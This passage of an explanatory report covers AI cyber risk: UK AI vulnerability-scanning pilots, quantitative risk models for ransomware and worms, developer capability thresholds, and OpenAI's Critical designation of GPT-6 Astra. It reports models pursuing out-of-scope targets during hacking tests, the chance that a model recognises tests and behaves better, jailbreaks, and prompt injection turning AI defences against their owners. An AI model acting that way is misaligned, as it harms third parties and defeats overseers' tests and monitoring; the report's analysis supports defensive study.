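The teams left the final judgement to people. One team used six AI agents in sequence, each challenging the previous agent's work, and then a member of staff checked every line. The centre found that agents produced possible flaws far faster than people could confirm them, and that many models near the frontier performed about equally well given a good procedure. It concluded that "Finding isn't the same as fixing", because each confirmed flaw still had to join the ordinary queue for repair.

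CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws* reports that the government confirmed a larger total in December 2026. Its pilot programme, Project Dromos, had found more than 1,300 flaws across 18 departments, and the government is providing another £24 million to expand AI-powered defences. A spokesperson said departments had fixed every critical weakness and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

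Departments appear to have fixed all the critical flaws, but it is less clear how many of the others they fixed. Parliamentary documents cited in *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI, în Marea Britanie* (Moise, 2026) give a more exact total of 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 code repositories, which two pilots identified and helped to fix. That could mean all 1,352 were fixed, but the spokesperson's statement covers only the critical ones. The account of the first trial likewise reports that all critical weaknesses were dealt with and gives no total for the rest, some of which were already harmless because of other protections.

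We also can't tell from the totals how many flaws the models missed. ControlPlane found problems in public-sector code months after the first trial, though the two searches may have covered different repositories. The government has not reported how long each repair took, which the patching example depends on.

A separate British programme did measure repair time. *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84%*, a February 2026 announcement from the UK's technology department (DSIT), describes a service that looks for weaknesses in the records that direct people to public-sector websites. The service alerts the responsible staff, explains the repair and tracks it until they finish. Average repair time fell from nearly two months to eight days, and the backlog fell by three-quarters. These figures cover only one type of weakness, despite the broader headline, and the department does not attribute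 the improvement to AI. They do show that clear instructions and follow-up can save weeks, and any AI repair system ought to report its repair time too.

### What CSIS and the NCSC recommend

CSIS wants American organisations to use frontier models to find their weaknesses now, ideally within months, and then to keep AI-enabled monitoring and repair running permanently. It proposes that:

- the executive branch act as a clearinghouse that decides which flaws to fix first and shares guidance
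- Congress require, or strongly encourage, a comprehensive search for weaknesses in government and civilian networks
- public money and technical help go to open-source developers, small businesses and local utilities
- CISA design a national system for tracking breaches, with a new federally funded research centre taking over the routine work
- experts review frontier models before and after release.

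The money for small organisations is the most important of these for the hospital, because without it a mandatory search would find more problems but leave the same two people to fix them. CSIS acknowledges that the strongest results for AI-enabled defence still come from controlled or pilot settings, and that there will be a period of severe vulnerability before defences are in place.

The NCSC's advice is more immediate and needs much less AI. Peter Haigh published it alongside the Zero Energy results in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine, he recommends that organisations remove internet access from anything that doesn't need it, know what they have connected and who owns it, and deal with vulnerabilities within hours. They should monitor continuously for intruders and be able to isolate a compromised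 system while keeping essential services going. Haigh also recommends passkeys, protected administrator accounts, tested backups and regular practice for incidents. Organisations should take offline any old systems they cannot scan, patch or monitor.

Haigh admits that none of this is new. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC, like CISA, has found that recent AI-assisted attacks exploited familiar weaknesses. Patching within hours is a very demanding target when the industry average may be 55 days, and most hospitals will miss it. Disconnecting unnecessary services is therefore especially valuable, because it protects the hospital from remote attackers however late the patch is.

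### Risks that come from defence

Defenders' own use of AI can also go wrong, and several of the ways are specific enough to test.

The most familiar problem is unequal access to AI models. In June 2026, a US export ban locked non-American users out of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*. The British results suggest that losing access to the best model may not matter much for scanning code, since weaker models did nearly as well and ControlPlane used ordinary ones. A shortage of people who can confirm and fix the flaws that models find could matter more. A government could test this by giving a large hospital and a small one the same model and the same planted flaws, then comparing how long each takes to repair them.

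Finding more flaws can also create a backlog of repairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new scanner doubles the number of confirmed flaws a hospital group finds each week, from 30 to 60, and its staff can fix 40. The backlog then grows by 20 a week and passes 1,000 within a year. The record of that backlog is a detailed list of the group's weaknesses, which would be useful to anyone who stole it. The group could spot the problem early by tracking how many serious flaws are waiting for repair and how old the oldest is.

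Automatic repair would reduce the backlog but could also cause harm. According to Conventus Law, the NCSC's planned Cyber Shield would use AI agents to find weaknesses and respond to threats, and later to make repairs automatically. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout, quoted in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, supports the plan but warns that in a hospital or a factory the wrong defensive action can be as disruptive as an attack. An attacker might also trigger such an action deliberately. CSIS reports attacks in which cleverly worded text made an AI defence act against its owner.

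Hurried repairs by people already disrupt services. CityNews' *Carney says threat of AI-powered cyberattacks will only increase* (2026) reports that, after the AI-assisted attack on Canada's government, Prime Minister Mark Carney said patching at the speed now required often leads to suspended services. A hospital could first try automatic fixes on a copy of its systems and record how often the original exploit still works, how often a fix breaks something the wards need, and how long a fix takes to undo. Requiring a person to approve each fix should prevent some failures, but the systems remain exposed while the fix waits for approval, so the test should also measure that delay.

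If many organisations rely on the same AI supplier, they all lose part of their defence on the same day when it has an outage, changes its safeguards or falls under an export ban. One British department built its scanning procedure out of reusable instructions for Claude, which made the work consistent but may also make it harder to switch models. Organisations that scan with the same model may also miss the same flaws. Running a second model over the same code would show how much the first one misses, and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre plans to use additional models in its next phase. To test for an outage, the hospital could cut off its main AI supplier for a day and see whether its staff still notice a simulated intruder.

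## How are likelihood and harm estimated?

Suppose a hospital can afford either an offline copy of its patient records or another person to install patches. To choose well, it needs to know how much harm each would prevent. A risk model can help to estimate this. Risk models are explicit accounts, often numerical, of how a capability leads to harm. A common starting point for cyberattacks is one multiplication:

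Expected yearly loss = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

"Expected" means the average over many possible years, so the loss in any single year could be far higher or lower. An attack fails if any necessary step fails, so the chance of success is itself a product:

Chance of success = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given success in step 1) × P(step 3, given success in step 2) × …

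### A worked case

In this example with invented numbers, 50 groups each attack 20 hospitals a year. They get into the network 50% of the time. Once inside, they take over an administrator's account 40% of the time. With that account, they copy the records 50% of the time, and after that they encrypt the systems 60% of the time. Each successful attack does $500,000 of damage.

Chance of success = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.06

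Expected yearly loss = 50 × 20 × 0.06 × $0.5 million = $30 million

| Change | Successful attacks a year | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60 | $30 million |
| AI raises the second step from 0.4 to 0.8 | 120 | $60 million |
| AI also doubles each group's attempts | 240 | $120 million |

Improvements multiply in the formula, so two moderate gains can increase harm more than one large gain. Bottlenecks matter because they have the most room to improve. A success rate of 20% can rise at most fivefold, while a rate of 90% can rise by at most a ninth.

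However, the formula puts no limit on the total, so it overstates the increase if the groups can't launder that many ransoms.

### SaferAI's nine scenarios

In December 2025, the AI risk management organisation SaferAI applied this formula to nine kinds of attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, argue that developers who measure only capability can't tell how much a safeguard reduces risk or whether it is enough.

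The researchers built their list of scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, then dropping combinations that were unrealistic, too similar to others, rare in the historical record or unlikely to benefit from AI. For each remaining scenario, they went through the 14 tactics then in MITRE ATT&CK and kept those whose failure would stop the attack. They also used crime statistics, case studies and security companies' reports to estimate a baseline, the risk if attackers had no useful AI. An outside expert reviewed each baseline.

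For example, in its baseline for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, SaferAI assumed ten criminal groups of about ten people, each making 200 attempts a year. It put the chance of spreading through the network at 65%, collecting files at 90% and encrypting them at 80%. The encryption figure is based partly on a report that 58% of backups fail during recovery. Including the other steps, the overall chance of success was 6.4%. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery. Ransom adds an average of $165,000 per victim, since roughly 30% of victims pay and the average payment is about $550,000.

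10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Murray and colleagues compared part of the model with real data. If all ransomware criminals earned as much per person as these groups, total ransom payments would be about $600 million a year. The company Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. The two figures are reassuringly close, but ransoms make up only a fifth of the damage in the model, and the comparison doesn't test the recovery costs. It also can't distinguish 200 attempts with a 6.4% success rate from 100 attempts with a 12.8% one.

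### From test scores to probabilities

Researchers have some data for the baseline, but none on how a ransomware group's chances of success change when its AI model can solve a particular puzzle. For that, they use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting experts' probability estimates.

SaferAI had already tried it on a single step. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts how likely a criminal group attacking a large American company was to create and deploy working malware. They showed the experts five of the 40 capture-the-flag tasks in Cybench. The fastest human team had needed 7 minutes for the easiest of the five and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the criminal group's chance of success if that task was the hardest its AI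 model could solve. Each expert wrote down an estimate, discussed it with their group of experts and revised it.

The experts started from a baseline of 25% supplied by professional forecasters. They estimated that models of the time raised the chance to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. If nothing else changed, the higher chance at this step would multiply expected losses by 1.2 to 1.4 for models of the time and by 1.6 to 2.6 for the more capable model.

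The sample was very small. SaferAI invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and seven answered every question in the two-hour workshop. The researchers then excluded two people who had misunderstood the question. The remaining experts still disagreed widely, and Murray and colleagues present the pilot mainly as a demonstration of the method.

For the December study, SaferAI added BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each number in the ransomware model, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. Each expert had to make, discuss and revise 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten numbers at each of five levels of AI ability.

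This took so much work that the human experts covered only the scenario with smaller companies. Most of the study's estimates therefore come from a language model. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented cybersecurity experts, and one real expert checked the answers for implausible values.

SaferAI combined the answers in a Bayesian network, a graph in which each point is an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities depend on which. Arrows lead from the benchmark score to the chance of completing each step, the number of groups, their attempts and the damage. SaferAI then draws random values from the experts' ranges many thousands of times and calculates the loss each time. Each draw uses only one expert's answers, so that a consistently pessimistic expert's estimates stay together.

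### What the estimates show

The table shows how expected losses changed from the baseline when attackers could use the best AI available in October 2025 without restrictions.

| Scenario | Attacker | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing to redirect invoice payments | One amateur | Rises most |
| Data theft with purchased passwords | One to three people | Rises |
| Phishing to steal and sell passwords | One to three people | Rises |
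| Denial of service | About ten professionals | Rises |
| Ransomware, smaller company | About ten professionals | Rises |
| Ransomware, large company | About ten professionals | Falls |
| Sabotage, small infrastructure | Cyber-capable state | Rises |
| Sabotage, large infrastructure | Cyber-capable state | Rises |
| Espionage | Leading cyber state | Falls |

The two falls are hard to believe, since an attacker who finds AI unhelpful can stop using it. Murray and colleagues mention two explanations. The simulated experts predicted that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average. This means that at least part of the fall comes from the method.

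Ranges within a scenario are wide. These are the simulated experts' estimates for ransomware against smaller companies, again with the best AI of October 2025:

| Quantity | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 4 | 12 | 58 |
| Chance of getting in | 18% | 66% | 93% |
| Chance of gaining higher privileges | 18% | 76% | 95% |
| Chance of spreading through the network | 45% | 70% | 86% |
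| Recovery cost per attack | $0.28 million | $0.70 million | $1.84 million |

The most likely number of groups rose from 12 to 18 with AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. That increase is much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate.

The human experts were even less certain. Their estimates for individual steps differed from the simulated ones by only 6% on average, but they expected much larger increases in the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage. As a result, their estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times higher. If the human experts are right, SaferAI's figures for the other eight scenarios are probably too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using any of the exact numbers to make decisions.

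### A model of destructive worms

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied worms (self-spreading programs) that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. Both work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit research organisation.

In the scenario, AI helps a hacker find a serious flaw in widely used software and write an "elite exploit" for it. The exploit works on more than 10 million systems, needs no click from the victim and lets the attacker run any code with administrator privileges. The hacker then builds a worm by combining the exploit with code that copies the worm to new machines and damages their files. Once released, the worm is very hard to control.

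Halstead and Righetti's main evidence that the exploit is the bottleneck comes from 2017. In April, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits developed by the US National Security Agency, and by the end of June the WannaCry and NotPetya worms had used them. These are the only major worms after 2008 in the dataset that Halstead and Righetti use, although individual hackers often launched worms before 2005, when security was weaker. Two attacks are not much evidence, and North Korea and Russia, which launched them, have far more resources than a lone hacker. But the timing suggests that the attackers had lacked a suitable exploit.

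The model divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, capability is the probability that its members could launch such a worm within a year if they wanted to. Willingness is the probability that at least one of them would do so if able.

*p* = capability × willingness

Expected damage = [1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)] × damage per attack

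The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. The calculation stops at the first major attack, because that attack could prompt better defences or inspire imitators.

Halstead and Righetti made their own estimates and, with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). Thirteen superforecasters responded in each round, along with eight experts in the first and only four in the second. Respondents compared a world without further AI progress with one in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. By default, they assumed that the AI was open-weight and had no safeguards.

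In the second world, the risk model gives extra expected damage of roughly $1–10 billion a year from the first major worm. Respondents also estimated the overall risk directly. Their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

The direct estimates look high compared with the historical record. Halstead and Righetti put the damage at about $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. That averages about $0.4 billion a year from 1998 to 2023, although there are no reliable figures for earlier worms. If the respondents' total reached at least $10 billion after rising no more than fivefold, they must have started from at least $2 billion. They may have thought the world had been lucky. An accidental kill switch stopped WannaCry after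 seven hours, and the report estimates that the worst versions of these worms could have cost about $100 billion.

### What drives the worm estimates

Most survey respondents thought some hobbyist would release a destructive worm if hobbyists could. They disagreed far more about organised criminals and states. The figures below are median estimates of willingness over a year.

| Attacker | Halstead and Righetti | Experts | Superforecasters |
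|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professional hackers | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Teams of ten experienced hackers | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| Cyber-capable states | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| The most capable states | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Halstead and Righetti give criminal teams a low figure because none is known to have launched a worm that it expected to cause widespread destruction. Such an attack would draw attention, which is bad for criminals' business. The group behind Conficker, a worm that infected about 10 million systems in 2008, never used it for a major attack because the worm had drawn too much attention.

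This disagreement can more than double the expected damage. Suppose, using invented capability figures, that professional hackers have a 25% chance of being capable of an attack, criminal teams have a 50% chance, and no other class can attack. With the authors' willingness figures, the chance of an attack is about 23%. Changing only the criminal teams' willingness from 4% to the superforecasters' 90% raises it to 57%. At $10 billion per attack, the expected damage rises from $2.3 billion to $5.7 billion.

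The damage figure can change the result much more. Assuming the worst case instead of another WannaCry multiplies the result by 100, regardless of how willing the attackers are.

The model treats everyone in a class as equally capable, so either all professional hackers can build the worm or none can. This simplification probably makes the risk look too low, because ability varies within a class. If ten hackers were willing and each independently had a 25% chance of being able, the chance that at least one could attack would be 94% (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate number for the size of each class might have been better.

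### Linked steps and responding defenders

Multiplying the average success rates of separate steps gives the wrong answer when the same cause affects them all. Suppose half of hospitals are badly run, and attackers complete each of four steps 90% of the time at those hospitals and 10% of the time at the well-run ones. The average for each step is 50%, which suggests that about 6% of attacks succeed (0.5⁴). The true figure is about 33%, because attackers complete all four steps at about 66% of the badly run hospitals and almost none of the others.

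SaferAI avoids this error in principle by asking for the chance of each step given success in the one before. But an expert can easily forget that an intruder who has already passed three steps is probably in a badly run hospital. Murray and colleagues also treat each step as either a success or a failure. An intruder who gets in but sets off an alarm counts as successful, even though the alarm makes every later step harder.

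Small errors compound as a model becomes more detailed. If an analyst multiplies ten quantities and overestimates each by 10%, the result is about 2.6 times the correct value. Halstead and Righetti prefer a simpler model partly for this reason, but a hospital couldn't use theirs to decide which step of an attack to defend against.

Neither calculation includes a detailed response from defenders. SaferAI left out new defences because it expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. In the worked case, if hospitals halved the attackers' chance of getting in, the loss would fall from $120 million to $60 million. Defenders have made improvements on this scale before. After a series of worms, Microsoft changed the default update settings in Windows XP in 2004, and the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%. The estimates are therefore more useful for deciding whether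 to strengthen defences than for forecasting what will happen.

### Rare losses and missing precedents

A 1% yearly chance of losing $100 billion has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $1 billion a year. A government can budget for the certain loss, but the rare one might bankrupt insurers and close hospitals all at once. Averages hide this difference, and the most extreme losses are the hardest to estimate. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, a minority of very high values pulled the human experts' average above the middle half of their combined estimates. Murray and colleagues suggest estimating extreme losses separately. Asking for the chance of a $10 billion worm, as Halstead and Righetti did, is a simple way to start.

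Experts also find it hard to judge events without precedent. One of SaferAI's nine experts gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. In the worm survey, estimates of willingness ranged from almost 0% to more than 60% for every class of attacker. Averaging helps if people's mistakes are independent, but five characters played by the same language model are likely to share its mistakes. The characters agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but this doesn't mean they were more accurate.

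Multiplying a baseline doesn't work for a completely new attack. If hobbyists have never attacked a particular kind of industrial plant, the baseline is zero, and any multiple of it is zero. Even a recent scenario can be too narrow. Halstead and Righetti leave out worms that change their code after release, but CleverHans describes an experimental worm that devises a new attack for each target, so patching a single flaw does not stop it.

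### When the benchmark runs out

Once two models saturate SaferAI's benchmarks, its network gives them the same risk estimate, even if one is far more dangerous. SaferAI can switch to harder tests, but the experts would then have to give new answers, because their old ones refer to the old tasks.

Some of the tests are only weakly linked to the steps they are used to estimate. SaferAI uses Cybench to estimate how well an attacker spreads through a network, although only a few of its tasks involve more than one server. It also uses Cybench for ransom negotiations, reasoning that its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well a criminal could encrypt files. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark suits these purposes. A cyber range would better measure the ability to spread through networks, but no technical test is likely to predict how much a company will pay in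 ransom.

### What a wide range can still tell us

Even a wide range of estimates can be enough to make a decision. Suppose, hypothetically, that a safeguard would prevent half of an expected loss of between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. If the safeguard costs $50 million a year, it is worth buying at either end of the range. If it costs $2 billion a year, it is worth buying only if the expected loss is above $4 billion, so it would make sense to pay for better evidence first.

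Separate estimates also help people decide which evidence to look for. Two people who call the risk from worms "serious" may not realise that one puts the chance that criminal teams would release a worm at 4% and the other at 90%. Once they have written down these numbers, they can investigate why criminals have held back so far. Halstead and Righetti see this as a major advantage of numbers over qualitative judgement, which is also prone to bias but makes disagreements harder to locate.

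People may remember the number and forget the range. "$102 million a year" sounds like a measurement, but most of its inputs are informed guesses. It would be more honest to say that the loss is probably in the tens or hundreds of millions. The hospital may only need to compare its options. If an offline copy of the records would prevent more harm than another member of staff under every plausible set of inputs, the hospital doesn't need to know the total loss to choose between them.

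### Checking estimates against events

Waiting to see whether a disaster happens is a very slow way to test a forecast. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of a $10 billion worm at 5% and another at 15%. The chance of ten years without such a worm is 60% if the first is right and 20% if the second is, so a decade without one would favour the first forecaster by only three to one. The survey's estimates are even harder to test, because they depend on AI reaching a certain level and can't be checked if it doesn't.

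Parts of an estimate can be checked much sooner. The median expert in the worm survey expected AI to give hackers elite exploits by 2031, and the median superforecaster said 2029. Both answers predate Claude Mythos Preview. Halstead and Righetti now consider them conservative and find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model at Mythos Preview's level, without safeguards, would be enough to give hackers such exploits. The respondents seem to have underestimated the speed of AI progress, but this doesn't show whether their damage estimates were too high or too low.

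The SaferAI study found that the number of attempts per attacker was not the main reason for the increase in risk in any of its nine scenarios. The simulated experts thought that police attention and a lack of infrastructure would hold attackers back. Vapor Panda's later attacks on more than 200 organisations in 11 days suggest that these limits are weaker than the experts thought. The next version of the model should probably allow for many more attempts, although one campaign isn't enough to overturn an estimate about nine kinds of attack.

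To check their forecasts better, forecasters need to define each quantity precisely and publish a prediction for it in advance. If they check only the total, they might miss that they predicted too many groups and too low a success rate, because the two errors can cancel out. The conflicting counts of Vapor Panda's victims show why definitions matter. Forecasters should also state what they assume about defences, so that a fall in losses after hospitals start patching faster doesn't look like a forecasting mistake. The number of failed attempts is the hardest quantity to check, because criminals don't publish them and victims often don't notice them. The national breach-tracking system that CSIS proposes would be much more useful for this purpose if it also recorded attacks that organisations detected and stopped.

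## How do developers turn risk assessments into release decisions?

Developers can't postpone every release until someone has a reliable estimate of the harm a model might do, so most large developers decide in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards, then test for those abilities. Under this kind of if-then commitment, if a model has one of these abilities, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and it stops making the model more capable until those safeguards are ready.

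Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, traces if-then commitments to a proposal that METR, where he is policy director, made in early 2023. By the time of his talk, up to 20 companies had promised to publish such policies. People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can still agree on one, because it requires nothing if the models never arrive. Painter has also seen these policies change companies internally, because managers have a commercial reason to hire security staff once weak security could delay the next model.

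### From scenario to release

For the hospital scenario, the process might go like this, with invented details:

1. **Threat scenario.** Four criminals use a model to attack hospitals that are slow to install updates.
2. **Capability threshold.** The model can turn a newly published patch into a working exploit without expert help.
3. **Test.** With its safeguards off, the model gets 30 recent patches, and testers count the working exploits.
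4. **Safeguard.** The developer trains the model to refuse such requests, adds software that blocks them, and checks who its customers are.
5. **Release decision.** Testers try to get around the safeguards, and the developer then releases the model, restricts it or delays it.

The threshold leaves out two parts of the scenario that affect the harm, the hospitals' three-week delay in patching and the gang's trouble laundering money. This is reasonable because a developer controls neither, but it means that a model that crosses the threshold has only made the scenario possible.

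Developers often test a model before and after adding safeguards, and again close to release, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum recommends basing release decisions on several kinds of evidence, because a single test rarely settles whether a model has crossed a threshold. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

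### Where the companies agree and differ

Every member of the Forum has published a framework that treats advanced cyberattacks as a major risk. Most of their thresholds are met when a model either significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or can carry out a whole attack by itself. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a warning sign.

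The frameworks generally cover skilled attackers in much less detail. The Forum suggests that these attackers may gain less from AI at first, but notes that they could do the most harm. It does not settle how to weigh a small benefit to thousands of novices against a large benefit to one skilled group.

The table paraphrases three companies' wording as of January 2026 and applies it to a model that could do what the hospital gang needs.

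| Company | The model crosses the threshold if it... | Would the gang's model cross it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for example by automating attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws | Probably |
| Anthropic | significantly improves or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-days, writing complex malware or running large, stealthy intrusions | Only if ransomware against a slow hospital is "sophisticated" |
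| Google DeepMind | helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Depends on how many gangs would use it and how many hospitals are exposed |

Google's wording comes closest to setting a threshold on risk itself, so applying it would require risk estimates as uncertain as SaferAI's. Anthropic's examples are tasks a tester can give a model. Whether a model fits OpenAI's wording depends heavily on how well protected the target is.

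Meta's lowest cyber threshold involves an automated break-in to a company network that is fully patched and protected by multi-factor authentication. The hospitals in the scenario are three weeks behind on patches, so a model could take over all of them without crossing that threshold. Thresholds based on well-protected targets give little warning of danger to poorly protected ones, so a developer that uses them also needs a lower threshold, as OpenAI has.

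### GPT-6 Astra reaches "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's thresholds. Above High is Critical, which a model reaches by meeting either of two conditions:

- **The zero-day condition.** Without human intervention, the model can find flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them.
- **The attack condition.** Given only a general goal, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish.

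OpenAI's models approached these levels quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag test in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In December, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. In February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as High.

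Six months later, after a few days of tests on the unreleased GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also isolated the systems used for testing, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent.

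"Cannot rule out" is a much easier standard to meet than "has shown", so it triggers precautions earlier. This makes sense when missing a real danger would do far more harm than taking unnecessary precautions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause costs $200 million and would prevent $5 billion of harm if the model is Critical. The pause is worthwhile if the chance that the model is Critical exceeds 4%.

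On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked the company's new safeguards to both Astra and the attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI had also paused certain training for two weeks, and it did not restart one large training run until 28 August.

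On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI based the designation on benchmarks and expert-led assessments.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. On this set, Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while writing far fewer tokens, and it also found and used two zero-days.

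In the expert-led work, Astra wrote an exploit for a hardened browser. When the browser opened a file, the exploit escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

OpenAI released Astra but restricted access to its strongest cyber abilities. A small group of testers would get these first, followed by defenders in an access programme called Daybreak Blue. Other users would get a version that refuses more requests, and OpenAI warned that this version would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

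In November OpenAI gave a few vetted customers GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialised model that it also rated Critical, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. A Critical rating has therefore determined who gets the model and with which safeguards, but has not prevented its release.

### What outsiders could check

OpenAI did not explicitly say which condition Astra had met, but its summary closely follows the zero-day condition. The published evidence does not fully match that condition, which requires exploits in "many" systems without human intervention. OpenAI described work on V8, a browser and an operating system, and said only that Astra doesn't need a person to guide each step. Experts led the most impressive tests, and OpenAI did not explain how much they contributed.

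Caution is a good enough reason to designate a model before the evidence is complete, but an outsider could not have derived OpenAI's designation from what it published in September. AISI's later results on Zero Energy, where the models received only an objective, independently supported the designation and were more relevant to the attack condition.

Claims about new flaws are the easiest to check, because the people who maintain the software can confirm them. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser. Mozilla classed them as high severity and has begun releasing fixes.

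Outsiders have much less evidence about the safeguards. OpenAI tested its models against jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. It reports that Astra refused 91.5% of these requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, but Astra's result depends on which jailbreaks OpenAI chose to include. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other protections, including software that blocks suspicious requests and stricter limits for risky accounts.

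OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat what happened at Hugging Face. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a model that misbehaves 3% of the time would still pass 100 such tests in a row about one time in twenty. A model might also recognise the test and behave better than usual. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports that OpenAI was still worried about this in November.

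OpenAI's final judgement was that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company did not quantify this, so even someone with all of its data could reasonably disagree.

### Safety cases

A safety case makes that kind of judgement easier to examine. It is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The nuclear, aviation and railway industries have used safety cases for years. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows what one might look like for a model's cyber abilities.

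Their template starts with a broad claim, that releasing the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk, and breaks it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to test:

1. The model creates no unacceptable risk through familiar kinds of attack. (A separate branch of the argument covers new kinds.)
2. In particular, it does not let a non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as an apprentice security specialist could.
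3. Certain puzzles are a good stand-in for that work.
4. The model scored no higher than an apprentice on those puzzles.

Test results support only the last claim. The argument also depends on the puzzles being realistic and the list of attacks being complete. The template requires developers to state such assumptions and has a place for "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might fail.

The template concentrates on the easiest ways to cause harm. If a model can't help a novice with a basic attack, it probably can't help with anything worse. Nobody can test for new kinds of attack in advance, so developers would monitor how people use the model and revise the argument if something unexpected appears.

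Goemans and colleagues did not try to calculate the risk, because they thought a number would suggest more rigour than the field had. They also left considering the model's benefits to whoever decides how much risk is acceptable.

All of this was an inability argument, a claim that the model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing even without safeguards. The claim was plausible for 2024 models. By February 2025 Painter was warning that such arguments were getting harder to make, because models kept solving tasks that testers expected them to fail. He feared that developers would keep making half-hearted inability arguments after they stopped being true.

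Nobody could make one for Astra. OpenAI argued instead that its safeguards would stop people from misusing the model, and that the model was unlikely to attack anyone unprompted. Goemans and colleagues had listed both types of argument, under the names "control" and "trustworthiness", but did not develop them. OpenAI did not present its September statement as a safety case, but the same structure fits it:

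| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals can't use Astra for serious attacks | Refusal tests, blocking software, restricted access | A new jailbreak, or theft of the weights |
| Astra won't attack outsiders on its own | No attempts in the tests modelled on Hugging Face | Astra recognised the tests |
| Monitoring would stop it if it did | OpenAI's retrospective tests of the safeguards it had in July | An attack that the monitor doesn't recognise |

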